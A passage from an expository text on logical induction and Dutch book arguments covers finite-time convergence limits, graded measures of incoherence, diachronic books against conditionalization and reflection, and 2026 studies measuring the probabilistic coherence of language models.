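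Provability Induction implies that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of theorems eventually stay above 0.95, but the same construction can postpone the day this begins. If someone replaces the inductor's first million days of prices with zeros, that day comes after the millionth. No fixed day is therefore late enough for all logical inductors.

### How long the wait can be

Given any logical inductor for arithmetic, no program can take a sentence and a margin of error and return a day after which the sentence's price always stays within that margin of its limit. With such a program, anyone could compute the limit prices by looking up the right day and running the logical inductor until then. But the limit prices are coherent with the axioms of arithmetic, and no program can compute such coherent prices.

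Garrabrant and colleagues prove something stronger, in which the timetable has to be right only about theorems. Suppose a program *f* takes a sentence and a margin ε, and returns a day with the following property: if the sentence is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. For sentences that are not theorems, *f* may return any day at all. Someone who had *f* could then find out whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

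1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin ε, and a day later than the one *f* gives for that margin, on which the price is 1 − ε or less.

If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search through the prices never does, because *f* is right about theorems. If the sentence is not a theorem, it has no proof, but by Non-Dogmatism its limit price is below 1. Suppose the limit is 0.97. The price is then below 0.99 on all late enough days, so the search through the prices succeeds with a margin of 0.01. This search has to try smaller and smaller margins because a sentence without a proof can have a high limit price, and 0.97 would pass any check with a margin of 0.1.

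One of the searches always ends, and we can tell from which one ends whether the sentence is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, because such a program could also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which is impossible. So no program can compute *f*.

The same is true of a much simpler reasoner, who prices each sentence at 0 until the deductive process publishes it and at 1 afterwards. Every theorem has some day after which its price is close to 1, but there is no general method of finding that day. If a program could compute, for any sentence, a day by which the process would publish it if it were a theorem, one could decide whether the sentence is a theorem by waiting until that day and checking. This still supports the complaint by Mercier and colleagues about prices that are computable only in the limit.

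Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time underspecified, since it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions it tries as prices. They expect that any logical inductor that spends less time on each day's prices will need more days for its prices to settle, and they leave measuring this trade-off as an open problem. They also describe the running time as "abysmal". The algorithm has to test each candidate price list against every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the traders want to trade, and the number of assignments can double with each extra sentence.

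Their proof does contain a guarantee for finite times, although it is extremely weak and they do not draw attention to it. The pool of traders gains less than $1 and its members' scaled-down budgets add up to $2, so no trader's scaled-down winnings reach $3. Before scaling, trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars therefore wins less than 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars. This limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $1, and about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars for the hundredth with the same budget.

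The trader behind Provability Induction gains at least $0.05 on each theorem it buys, so it can make roughly 120 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> purchases before reaching the ceiling. This limits how many times the trader can exploit the algorithm's mistakes, but not when those mistakes occur. The trader must wait for a proof after each purchase, the proof can take any length of time, and the algorithm may underprice other theorems in the meantime. The ceiling applies only to one algorithm with one ordering of the traders, and the criterion itself sets none.

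### Measuring incoherence on one day

The classical test applies to a single day's prices, but it shows only whether they are coherent. A reasoner with credence 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain fails it just as one with 0.6 and 0.6 does. In 2002 Mark Schervish, Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld began to measure incoherence by the size of the loss that a bettor is sure to be able to force on the reasoner, relative to the size of the bets.

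Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a simple version of this measure. The bettor may buy and sell any tickets he likes, provided that their prizes add up to no more than $1, and a ticket he sells counts the same as a ticket he buys. The reasoner's *guaranteed loss* is the most that he can be certain of winning. In the notation of de Finetti's theorem, where *c* lists her prices, *w* lists the truth values in one possible case and *S* lists the tickets she buys, it is the largest value of

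min<sub>*w*</sub> *S·(c − w)*

over all books *S* with |*S*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*S<sub>n</sub>*| ≤ 1. The bettor chooses the book, and the minimum picks out the case in which he does worst.

This loss equals the distance from her prices to the nearest coherent prices, where the distance between two price lists is the largest difference between their prices for any one sentence. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits the general connection between guaranteed losses and distances to earlier work, including a 2015 paper by Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger.

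At the prices 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent prices are 0.5 and 0.5, a gap of 0.1 for each sentence. The bettor's best book is to sell her half a ticket on rain and half a ticket on no rain. She pays $0.60 and collects $0.50, so her guaranteed loss is also 0.1.

For one half of the proof, suppose some coherent list is within *d* of her prices for every sentence. At the coherent prices, every book has at least one case in which the bettor wins nothing. Replacing those prices with hers changes what he receives by at most *d* per ticket, and he has at most one ticket's worth, so he can't be certain of more than *d*. The other half uses the *minimax theorem*, by which it makes no difference which side moves first in games of this kind. Let an opponent choose a coherent list first, and let the bettor reply. His best reply is to put his whole stake on the sentence where her price is furthest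 from the opponent's, which wins him exactly that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent list whose largest gap from her prices is smallest.

Other ways of limiting the bettor give other numbers, and each has its own matching distance.

| Limit on the bettor | His best book against prices of 0.6 and 0.6 | Her guaranteed loss | Matching distance to 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes of at most $1 in total | Half a ticket on each sentence | $0.10 | Largest gap: 0.1 |
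| At most one ticket on each sentence | One ticket on each | $0.20 | Sum of the gaps: 0.2 |
| Squares of the ticket numbers add up to at most 1 | About 0.71 of a ticket on each | About $0.14 | Straight-line distance: about 0.14 |

The straight-line distance is the one in de Finetti's nearest-point method. The choice of measure can change which of two reasoners counts as more incoherent. Suppose two reasoners price the ten sentences that give the possible values of the 87,653rd digit of π. A careful reasoner prices each at 0.1, and a careless one prices each at 0.5, so that her prices add up to 5. The only coherent list has 1 for the true value and 0 for the others. The careful reasoner is more incoherent by the largest gap, which is 0.9 for her and 0.5 for the careless one, but much less incoherent by the sum of the gaps, which is 1.8 for her and 5 for the careless one.

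The careful reasoner is badly incoherent by all three measures, because the bettor knows the digit. A graded test still requires logical omniscience, as the classical test does, as long as its possible cases are those that logic and arithmetic permit.

The mathematics does not depend on that choice of cases, however. One could measure the distance from a day's prices to the nearest weighted average of that day's plausible worlds. Suppose the deductive process has shown that exactly one of the ten values is correct but not which one. The careful reasoner's distance is then 0. The careless reasoner's is 0.4, since the bettor can sell her a tenth of a ticket on each value for a total of $0.50 and pay out $0.10. The reasoner who prices everything at 0 on day 23 is at distance 1, the maximum, because "0=0 or 0≠0" is true in every plausible world. This measure keeps the settlement rule of logical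 induction, so the reasoner does not need to know the digit, and it can identify flaws in her prices on the day she sets them.

Running the test still takes a lot of work, since checking coherence is hard even for a finite list of sentences. The result also depends on which sentences are on the list. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, adding a sentence can raise the guaranteed loss but never lower it, so a score of 0 on a short list doesn't rule out a positive score on a longer one.

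### Why a smaller gap is worth having

The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with De Bona, has argued that even if no reasoner can be perfectly coherent, it is worth being nearly so, and that the benefits grow as a reasoner gets closer to the ideal. One benefit is a smaller guaranteed loss, at least for someone who might meet a bettor, and another is greater accuracy.

The *Brier score* of a list of credences is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and the truth values, so a lower score is better. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If the reasoner moves to the nearest coherent credences by straight-line distance, 0.5 and 0.5, her score is 0.50 in both cases. In general, moving to the nearest coherent credences lowers the Brier score in every possible case by at least the square of the distance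 moved. Dragonevskiy states this result, which extends a 2009 theorem by Joel Predd and several co-authors. Here the distance is about 0.14 and its square is 0.02, which is exactly how much her score improves and also the sum that de Finetti's bettor wins with his nearest-point book.

The reasoner benefits even if she becomes only partly coherent. With credences of 0.55 and 0.55, her score is 0.505 in both cases, and her guaranteed loss has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. Every step along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences improves her accuracy whatever the truth is, and moving halfway leaves her with at most half her original guaranteed loss. This is a strong argument for reducing incoherence, because it doesn't require her to know anything about the weather.

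The argument depends on which direction she moves. Credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain are coherent, but if it rains their score is about 1.8, far worse than the 0.52 she started with. So the more coherent of two reasoners is not always the more accurate, and a reasoner does not always benefit from becoming coherent.

She also needs to know the possible cases to find the nearest coherent credences, which again seems to require logical omniscience. But Dragonevskiy's theorem also lets her move towards a set larger than the set of coherent credences, provided that it is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) and contains every possible truth assignment. The averages of a day's plausible worlds form such a set, because a correct proof never rules out the actual truth. A reasoner can therefore be sure that her accuracy improves even if she corrects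 only the errors she can find.

### Bettors who hold only a few tickets

The traders in logical induction have limited time to write their orders. Dragonevskiy instead limits the number of sentences in a book. A bettor in the class *T<sub>k</sub>* may trade tickets on at most *k* sentences at once, and the sentences must fit one of a fixed list of logical rules. With two tickets, a bettor can make a book on a sentence and its negation, or on the same claim in two wordings. With three, the book can be on a conjunction or on *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ.

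A book that needs three tickets can be invisible to a bettor who holds only two. Suppose that someone has tossed three coins, A, B and C, and that the reasoner is certain of each of these claims:

- A≠B: coins A and B show different faces.
- B≠C: coins B and C show different faces.
- A≠C: coins A and C show different faces.

Any two of the claims can be true together. For example, A≠B and B≠C both hold if A and C show heads and B shows tails. The prices of any pair are therefore coherent, and no two-ticket book exists. But at least two of the three coins must match, so the claims can't all be true. A bettor can sell her a ticket on each claim for $3 in total. The tickets pay at most $2, so she loses at least $1, or a third of a dollar per ticket. The nearest coherent prices are 2/3 for each claim, also a third away from hers.

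Relative coherence had the same limitation, because it tested only for contradictions among one or two sentences. Whatever the limit on tickets, some Dutch books will exceed it, and these can cause large losses. In a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49, a reasoner who is certain that each of the 49 numbers will be drawn passes the test against bettors limited to six tickets, because any six numbers could come up. A bettor with 49 tickets can sell her one on each number for $1 apiece and pay out only $6. Her guaranteed loss is about $0.88 per ticket, close to the highest possible.

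The limit makes the test feasible for very small values of *k*. If *k* is fixed, the number of books to examine grows only as fast as the *k*th power of the number of sentences, and each book has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases to check. A list of a thousand sentences has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which a computer can get through, but it has about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> sets of ten. With no limit on tickets the problem is NP-complete, as an earlier section explained.

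The estimate for fixed *k* also assumes that the tester knows which combinations of truth values are possible for each small set. The list of rules supplies this information, since the possible cases for a sentence and its negation are the same whatever the sentence means. Without the rules, even the case *k* = 1 is hard, because the general problem is NP-complete even for a single complicated sentence.

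A limit on tickets only partly excuses the reasoner from logical omniscience. Suppose she is certain of φ and of "if φ then ψ" but prices ψ at 0.1. A bettor sells her tickets on the first two for $2 and buys a ticket on ψ from her for $0.10. In every possible case her tickets bring in at most $1 more than she has to pay on ψ, so she loses at least $0.90. In the logic that Garrabrant and colleagues use, every line of a proof is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens, as ψ does here. If the reasoner has priced every line and is certain of the axioms, she must therefore be certain of the last line to avoid a sure loss to bettors limited to three tickets, however long the proof is.

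If her list contained every sentence of arithmetic, these bettors would force her to price every theorem at 1 and, through two-ticket books on negations, every sentence the axioms refute at 0. No program can set such prices. The limit on tickets helps her only with claims whose proofs she has not written out, such as the digit of π before she calculates it. That is a reasonable excuse for ignorance, but she has it only because her list is incomplete.

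Allowing small losses excuses her more generally. Dragonevskiy extends a result by the philosopher Ernest Adams about how doubt accumulates in a chain of inferences. Write δ for the amount by which the price of a conclusion may fall below the lowest value that its premises permit. After *n* steps from a starting sentence, where each step uses at most *m* further premises and she doubts each of these by at most ε, the doubt about the last conclusion is at most

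(doubt about the starting sentence) + *n* × (*m*ε + δ),

where doubt is 1 minus the price. Suppose she is certain of all the premises and δ is 0.01. Her credence can then drop by a cent at each step, from 1 at the start to 0.1 after 90 steps. A bettor with three tickets can win only one cent on each step, which is a third of a cent per ticket. A bettor without a limit can sell her the starting sentence and all 90 conditionals, buy the last conclusion, and win $0.90 on 92 tickets.

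A test that ignores losses below a third of a cent per ticket therefore lets a reasoner doubt the results of long proofs but penalizes her for doubting the results of short ones. Eells wanted a standard that varied with complexity in roughly this way. The test doesn't settle which long proofs she should doubt, or how much, and she can pass it and still be wrong about nearly everything.

### Language models as price-setters

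In 2026 several researchers applied tests of this kind to *language models*, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, by asking them for probabilities and treating the answers as prices. Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models 60 days of a share's returns and asked about 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of share and date. The average guaranteed loss per dollar staked ran from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while average Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B's losses almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions at once, but irrelevant remarks in the question could raise them about tenfold. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal also tested models with Dutch books. They concluded that models generally revise probabilities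 incorrectly when they receive new evidence, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. Dragonevskiy, in a single-author preprint, trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, penalising it for whatever a two-ticket bettor could win. The median loss on pairs of a sentence and its negation fell from 0.237 to about 0.003, but two of the four training runs produced models that either priced everything at 0.5 or gave extreme prices that were consistent with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy on claims of known truth largely prevented this. Eight of ten further runs met the preprint's preset standard for stability, the median loss was 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 0.848, against 0.832 for models trained without the bettor.

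The failed runs fit the earlier point about direction. Accuracy is guaranteed to improve only for a reasoner who moves to the nearest coherent prices, but a penalty on guaranteed losses is zero at any coherent prices, including 0.5 for every sentence and its negation. These uninformative prices protect against a two-ticket bettor as well as the best forecasts do.

The logical induction criterion rules out pricing everything at 0.5 forever, because proofs keep arriving. The one-day tests don't take later proofs into account, so they need a separate measure of accuracy. Dragonevskiy found the same weakness when testing untrained models. A model with seven billion parameters had a median guaranteed loss close to zero on questions asked in a single format, but it was almost completely confident in most of its answers, whether or not it had grounds to be. If a model is nearly certain of a consistent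 story, even a false one, a bettor can guarantee almost no winnings within one format. When the question changed format, the model's answers often changed too, and a bettor who bought in one format and sold in the other could win an average of $0.064 per dollar staked.

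## Bets made across time: conditionalization, reflection and changing prices

A reasoner whose prices are coherent on both Monday and Tuesday can still lose money for certain to a bettor who trades with her on both days. The loss comes from the way her prices change, so testing each day's prices separately cannot detect it. A set of bets that exploits such a change is called a diachronic Dutch book. Traders in logical induction also deal with the reasoner day after day, but the logical induction criterion permits most single price changes.

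### A book against a planned change

Suppose a doctor will learn tomorrow whether a patient's test for an infection is positive. Her credence that the test will be positive is 0.5, and her credence that it will be positive and the patient has the infection is 0.3. Her credence in the infection *given* a positive test is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. *Conditionalization* is the rule that if she learns that the test is positive, and nothing more, her new credence in the infection should be 0.6.

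Suppose she plans instead to lower it to 0.4. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people with such plans, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. Today the bettor sells her two tickets:

- For $0.60, a conditional ticket on the infection. If the test is positive, it pays $1 if the patient is infected and nothing otherwise. If the test is negative, she gets her $0.60 back.
- For $0.10, a side ticket that pays $0.20 if the test is positive.

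Both prices are fair by her own credences. The conditional ticket combines a $1 ticket on "positive and infected" with a ticket that pays $0.60 if the test is negative, and each is worth $0.30 to her. If the test is positive tomorrow, the bettor buys the conditional ticket back at her new price of $0.40.

| Test result | She pays today | She receives tomorrow | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $0.70 | $0.40 for the ticket and $0.20 from the side ticket | −$0.10 |
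| Negative | $0.70 | Her $0.60 back | −$0.10 |

The reasoner's loss doesn't depend on whether the patient is infected, because by then she holds no ticket on the infection. Without the side ticket she would lose $0.20 after a positive test and nothing after a negative one, which is only a weak Dutch book. With it, she loses $0.10 in either case. If she had planned to raise her credence to 0.8, the bettor would have reversed every trade and made the same $0.10. In general, she loses the gap between the two prices multiplied by her credence in a positive test. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that a reasoner who conditionalizes can't be Dutch-booked in this way.

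### What the bettor has to know

In the classical argument, the bettor needs only the reasoner's prices and some logic. When bets are made across time, he must also know today what price she will set tomorrow, because her planned price determines the size of the side ticket and the direction of every trade. If he bets on a fall to 0.4 and her credence instead rises to 0.8, buying the ticket back would leave her $0.30 ahead. He can decline to buy it, but then his result depends on the patient.

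Bas van Fraassen concluded that the book works only against someone who has committed herself in advance to a rule other than conditionalization, not against someone who changes her mind without having planned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the bettor can sometimes make a book without such a commitment. If she has a definite credence today that her price will fall to 0.4, he can add a bet that he wins if it does not. But the argument doesn't require her to have such a credence.

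The bettor must also know what the reasoner might learn, and the possibilities must form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out true. J. Dimitri Gallow showed in 2019 that without this condition a bettor can make a book even against someone who conditionalizes. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a prize is behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3, and a host who knows where it is will open either door 1 or door 3 to show that the prize is not there. Whichever door he opens, the reasoner learns that the prize is not behind it, and conditionalizing on that raises her credence in door 2 to 1/2. The bettor can therefore buy a ticket on door 2 from her today for $0.33 and sell it back to her tomorrow for $0.50, so she loses $0.17 wherever the prize is.

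"Not behind door 1" and "not behind door 3" are both true if the prize is behind door 2, so they do not form a partition. "The host opens door 1" and "the host opens door 3" do form one. If she conditionalizes on whichever of these she learns, and thinks the host picks at random when the prize is behind door 2, her credence in door 2 stays at 1/3 and the Dutch book can no longer be made against her. Gallow thinks real evidence need not form a partition. A defender of conditionalization can limit the rule to cases where it does, or insist that an ideal reasoner's evidence always does, a view Gallow attributes to Lewis.

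### Disagreeing with one's later self

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same kind of book to support a more controversial rule, the *reflection principle*. It requires a reasoner's current credence in a sentence, conditional on her credence in it at some later time being *r*, to be *r*.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Delia, who at the start of an evening has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10 pm she will be drunk and have credence 0.9 in that claim. Her credence conditional on this happening is still 0.7, because being drunk is no evidence about kebabs, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

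The book against Delia is the Lewis–Teller book with "my credence at 10 pm will be 0.9" in place of the positive test. At the start of the evening she sells the bettor a conditional ticket on kebabs being healthy for £0.70, and pays £0.04 for a side ticket that pays £0.20 if her credence is 0.9 at 10 pm. If it is, she then buys a ticket on kebabs for £0.90. She loses £0.20 on the kebab tickets and makes £0.16 on the side ticket, a net loss of £0.04. If it isn't, the conditional ticket is void and she loses the £0.04 she paid for the side ticket. This time the bettor doesn't need to know her plans, because he can look up her credence at 10 pm and act on it.

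Most philosophers think that Delia is being sensible. David Christensen gave a stronger example in 1991, in which a man has just taken a drug whose only effect will be to convince him, an hour later, that he can fly. Under Reflection, if he expects to be convinced, he should now think it likely that he can fly. Christensen concluded that the inconsistency revealed by bets made at different times is not generally irrational. The reason is easiest to see with two people. If one spouse prices a sentence at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, a bettor can buy from the first, sell to the second, and take £0.20 from their joint account. This does not show that either spouse is irrational, and a person's disagreement with her later self may be no worse.

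But Christensen's objection also applies to the Lewis–Teller book, which uses prices from two different times as well. Christopher Hitchcock tried to separate good diachronic books from bad ones by what the bettor has to know. His condition deals with William Talbott's case of a woman who had spaghetti last night and expects to have forgotten it in a year. A bettor may need to remember the dinner after she has forgotten it. The condition does not deal with the case of the flying man, because he forgets nothing.

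### Mahtani's test

Mahtani uses an analogy with logic to distinguish books that show incoherence from those that don't. A set of beliefs is inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. She proposes that a book shows incoherence only if it loses the reasoner money under every interpretation. Books against people who break the probability axioms pass this test. For example, whatever "rain" means, exactly one of the tickets on "rain" and "no rain" will pay.

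The book against Delia fails it. The bettor decides whether to offer the 10 pm ticket by looking at her actual credence, but whether the earlier ticket is void depends on what the words "my credence at 10 pm will be 0.9" mean. Suppose that "credence" means half of a person's credence, that Delia's credence does reach 0.9, and that "kebabs are healthy" is true. The words are then false, so the conditional ticket is void and the side ticket pays nothing, which costs her £0.04. She makes £0.10 on the 10 pm ticket, which she bought for £0.90, and ends £0.06 ahead.

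The same test does not count people as incoherent for being unsure of their own credences. Mahtani's example is Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but who is only 80% sure that her credence is 0.75. If she sells a ticket on "my credence is 0.75" for £0.80, she is bound to owe £1 and lose £0.20. Mahtani does not consider Charlotte incoherent, and she passes the test because reinterpreting "credence" turns the loss into a gain.

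The Lewis–Teller book survives reinterpretation, because the sentence the reasoner learns decides both whether the conditional ticket is void and whether the bettor buys it back. Mahtani nevertheless leaves conditionalization open, because she is unsure whether the bettor should be allowed to know what the reasoner would believe if she learned something. Some foresight is clearly too much. Suppose someone gives a 0.5 chance at breakfast to the cancellation of a cricket match, and 0.75 at lunch after storm clouds gather. A bettor who knew at breakfast what her credence would be at lunch could take £0.25 from her for certain, though she has done nothing wrong. Mahtani therefore lets the bettor know the reasoner's credences only once she has them. The Lewis–Teller book needs an exception to that rule, because the bettor must know in advance how the reasoner would respond to each piece of news.

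Joel Pust replied in 2021 that Mahtani's account of logical form is too narrow, and that people who violate reflection are incoherent on a more plausible account. Simon Huttegger defends reflection as an ideal of consistency, but holds that departing from it can sometimes be most rational.

Mahtani's test also requires logical omniscience. A reasoner who prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 0.1 passes, because "π" could mean some other number. But she faces a sure loss if she doubts that the axioms of arithmetic imply the digit's true value, because that implication is a logical truth and so holds under every interpretation.

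### Prices that keep moving

A trader in logical induction receives prices only as they occur, as Mahtani recommends. But one trader has some of the reasoner's future prices built in, just as another has a digit of π built in, so it can act at breakfast as if it knew about the storm clouds. It buys a ticket on the cancellation at $0.50 and sells it at lunch for $0.75. It gains $0.25 only once, so it does not exploit the reasoner. The criterion therefore gives the same result as Mahtani for the cricket example, without a special rule about foresight.

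A trader can, however, exploit a price that never settles. By the *Convergence* theorem, a logical inductor's price for each sentence approaches a limit. The theorem rests on a trader that repeatedly buys one ticket below $0.40 and sells it above $0.60, without having to predict the price. In the actual proof, the trader buys gradually as the price falls past the lower level and sells gradually as it rises past the upper one, because its orders must vary continuously with the price.

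A logical inductor's price may still swing any finite number of times before it settles, but a coherent reasoner who is sure that she will conditionalize must expect no more than two completed swings, however long she lives. This limit follows from a result of the mathematician Joseph Doob. By her own credences, any series of trades at her prices has an expected gain of zero. The patient trader gains at least $0.20 on every completed swing and can lose at most $0.40 on a ticket it is left holding, so $0.20 times the number of swings she expects cannot exceed $0.40.

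### Conditional prices

A trader can build a conditional ticket out of ordinary ones. Suppose ψ costs $0.50 and "φ and ψ" costs $0.30, so the price of φ given ψ is 0.6. The trader buys one ticket on "φ and ψ" and sells 0.6 of a ticket on ψ. Each side of the trade is worth $0.30, so it costs nothing up front. If ψ is false, neither ticket pays and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains $0.40 when φ is true and loses $0.60 when φ is false, as if it had bought φ for $0.60.

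On a given day, dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ may give a conditional price above 1. For example, a reasoner who has not yet learned that "φ and ψ" implies ψ might price the first at 0.12 and the second at 0.01, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. The definition in logical induction therefore caps a conditional price at 1, and also sets it to 1 when the price of ψ is 0.

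If a reasoner is a logical inductor, then her daily prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the same axioms with ψ added. This theorem is called *Closure under Conditioning*. In outline, a trader that could exploit the conditional prices could place the same bets on the ordinary market through conditional tickets. It would break even in worlds where ψ is false, so its risk would still be bounded, and it would exploit the ordinary prices too. One can therefore obtain a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by starting with one that has no axioms and conditioning it on the axioms one after another.

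The theorem compares prices on the same day, whereas the rule of conditionalization relates prices on different days. The theorem shows that the reasoner's conditional prices are reasonable, but it does not require her price for φ after the deductive process publishes ψ to equal her price for φ given ψ the day before. She could price φ given ψ at 0.6 on Monday, see a proof of ψ on Tuesday, and then price φ at 0.4. Once ψ is proved, its price goes to 1, so her ordinary and conditional prices for φ converge to the same value, but that value need not be near Monday's 0.6.

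### Expecting no change

The reasoner's own future prices are the output of a program, so she can price sentences about them, such as "my price for φ on day 100 will be above 0.5". From her prices for such sentences, she can calculate the price she expects to have. With ten levels (0, 0.1, ..., 0.9), she prices the claim that her future price will exceed each level, then averages the ten results. On day *n* the definition uses *n* levels, so the calculation becomes finer every day.

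Let *f* be a schedule that matches each day *n* with a later day *f*(*n*), for example 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and that a program can compute in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ<sub>*n*</sub>, the theorem called *No Expected Net Update* says that

P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) − (the price for φ<sub>*n*</sub> on day *f*(*n*) that she expects on day *n*) → 0.

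If she expects to price the claims at about 0.9 later, she must learn to price them at about 0.9 now.

The betting argument again uses a book made across time. Suppose that today she prices φ at 0.50 and expects to price it at 0.70 on day 100. A trader buys a ticket on φ from her for $0.50 and sells her, for $0.70, a bundle of tickets that pays whatever her price for φ is on day 100. On day 100 the trader sells the φ ticket back to her at that price and uses the money to pay what it owes on the bundle, keeping $0.20. The bundle's value differs between plausible worlds until the deductive process proves what the day-100 price was, so the trader must wait for that proof before repeating the trade. The trader exploits her if the opportunity keeps recurring.

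*Self-Trust* is closer to van Fraassen's principle because it involves a supposition. Roughly, if she supposes on day *n* that her price for φ<sub>*n*</sub> on day *f*(*n*) will be above *p*, her price for it under that supposition must be at least *p*, up to an error that tends to zero. The threshold is slightly blurred because a sharp one would bring back sentences like χ, which refers to its own price. Traders must act continuously for the same reason. By a related theorem, *Introspection*, she learns to be nearly certain that today's price lies within a range when it is well inside that range, so in the long run she resembles Charlotte only about exact values.

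Self-Trust seems to be a version of van Fraassen's principle, so it seems to raise the same worry about Delia. Suppose Delia gets drunk every Friday and prices "kebabs are healthy" at 0.9, then sobers up and prices it at 0.7. Her prices never settle, so she violates Convergence and is not a logical inductor. The criterion rules out a reasoner who does this every week, rather than telling her to defer to her Friday self. Self-Trust is plausible for a logical inductor because, by definition, no efficient trader can beat its later prices for ever.

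A single lapse can violate Reflection without violating the criterion, because the criterion's theorems constrain only the long run. For example, the reasoner whose prices all fall to 0 on day 23 might price "1+1=2" at 1 on day 22 while being certain that tomorrow's price will be 0. Permitting this is right in Christensen's example, in which a man foresees one bad hour and rightly ignores what he will think during it. But the criterion permits it only because it ignores every finite stretch of days, so it would also permit him to trust the drug.

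### When the news is a proof

Suppose the reasoner learns from a mathematical proof instead of a test result. Let E be "*prg* prints 0 on input 50" and H be "*helper* reports an error on input 50". She prices E at 0.5 and H given E at 0.6, and she will price H at 0.4 if she sees a proof of E.

By classical standards, a price of 0.5 for E is already incoherent, like the price of 0.1 for the digit of π, so a diachronic Dutch book adds nothing here. Only an incoherent reasoner can learn from proofs, because a coherent one is already certain of what they prove, and conditionalizing on something she is already certain of changes none of her credences.

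If plausible worlds settle the bets instead, her price for E is no longer a fault, but several conditions of the Lewis–Teller book fail. One is that she learns whether E is true by a set time. The doctor will learn tomorrow whether the test is positive, whereas the deductive process may publish neither E nor its negation for a million days. Until it does, the trader that sold her the conditional ticket and the side ticket for $0.70 is down $0.50 in plausible worlds where E and H are both true, because it owes $1.20 there. It makes its $0.10 only when E is proved or refuted, which never happens if the axioms leave E undecided.

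The book also assumes that she learns E and nothing else. A mathematical reasoner may change her prices overnight because she has been calculating, even though the deductive process has produced nothing new for her to conditionalize on.

Her rule for changing prices is, in one sense, more definite than the doctor's, because a market is a program and its prices for tomorrow are already determined. But running the program may take far longer than an efficient trader has. At best, a trader can have finitely many of those prices written into its own program, or notice a pattern in them. We also can't assume that both sides learn the news at the same time, since a trader may have run *prg* on input 50 before the proof appears. The betting argument for changing prices under relative coherence had the same problem.

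A trader can still exploit repeated, predictable departures from conditionalization. Suppose an efficiently computable series of such pairs of sentences exists, every E in it is eventually proved or refuted, and after each proof her price for H falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and stays there long enough for a trader to detect the change. A trader who makes one Lewis–Teller book at a time then gains $0.10 on every pair and never risks more than a fixed sum, so it exploits her. If her price falls to 0.4 after some proofs and rises to 0.8 after others, and no efficient method predicts which, the same trader loses about as often as it wins. So a logical inductor may depart from conditionalization every time, as long as its departures have no pattern that an efficient trader can find.

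### How much a book across time can take

The reasoner loses $0.10 to the Lewis–Teller book with $1 tickets and would lose $100,000 with million-dollar tickets, so the size of the loss tells us little unless something limits the stakes. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) limits them by the reasoner's wealth, under a condition called *bounded liability*. At every moment, her cash must cover the most she could owe on all the contracts she has sold, without offsetting them against contracts she holds.

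They define coherence across time as agreement between a reasoner's present probabilities and the average of the probabilities she expects to have after an update, which is the property that logical inductors approach under No Expected Net Update. Let *D* be the largest difference between the two for any event she is predicting. The largest share of her wealth that a bettor can be certain of taking is then

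*D* / (1 + *D*).

Suppose the doctor's credence in the infection would be 0.4 after a positive test, as before, and 0.2 after a negative one. Today her credence is 0.4, but the average of her two later credences is 0.3, so *D* is 0.1 and the bettor can take one eleventh of her money. If she has $100, he sells her a contract for $36.36 that pays $90.91 if the patient is infected. He also buys from her, for $27.27, a contract that pays $90.91 multiplied by her credence tomorrow. She now has $90.91 in cash. Tomorrow he buys from her a contract that pays $90.91 if the patient is infected, and the price he pays equals what she owes him on the contract on her credence. The two contracts on the infection cancel, and she ends with $90.91 whatever happens.

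Reason and colleagues prove that no other book guarantees a larger loss. Her sure loss *L*, averaged over her own predictions, cannot exceed *D* times the range of payoffs on the contracts she traded before the update. Bounded liability limits that range to 1 − *L*, the share of her wealth she has left. So *L* ≤ *D*(1 − *L*), which rearranges to the formula.

Since *D* is at most 1, no such book can take more than half of her wealth. The reasoner on day 22 can lose that much, because she is certain that 1+1=2 and certain that tomorrow she will price it at 0. With $100, she can spend $50 on a ticket that pays $50, and sell the bettor the same ticket tomorrow for nothing. She could not do this with a $60 ticket, because her remaining $40 would not cover the $60 she might owe on the ticket she sells. The limit depends on the rule against setting one contract off against another, since she could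 lose everything if she were allowed to hand back the ticket she holds.

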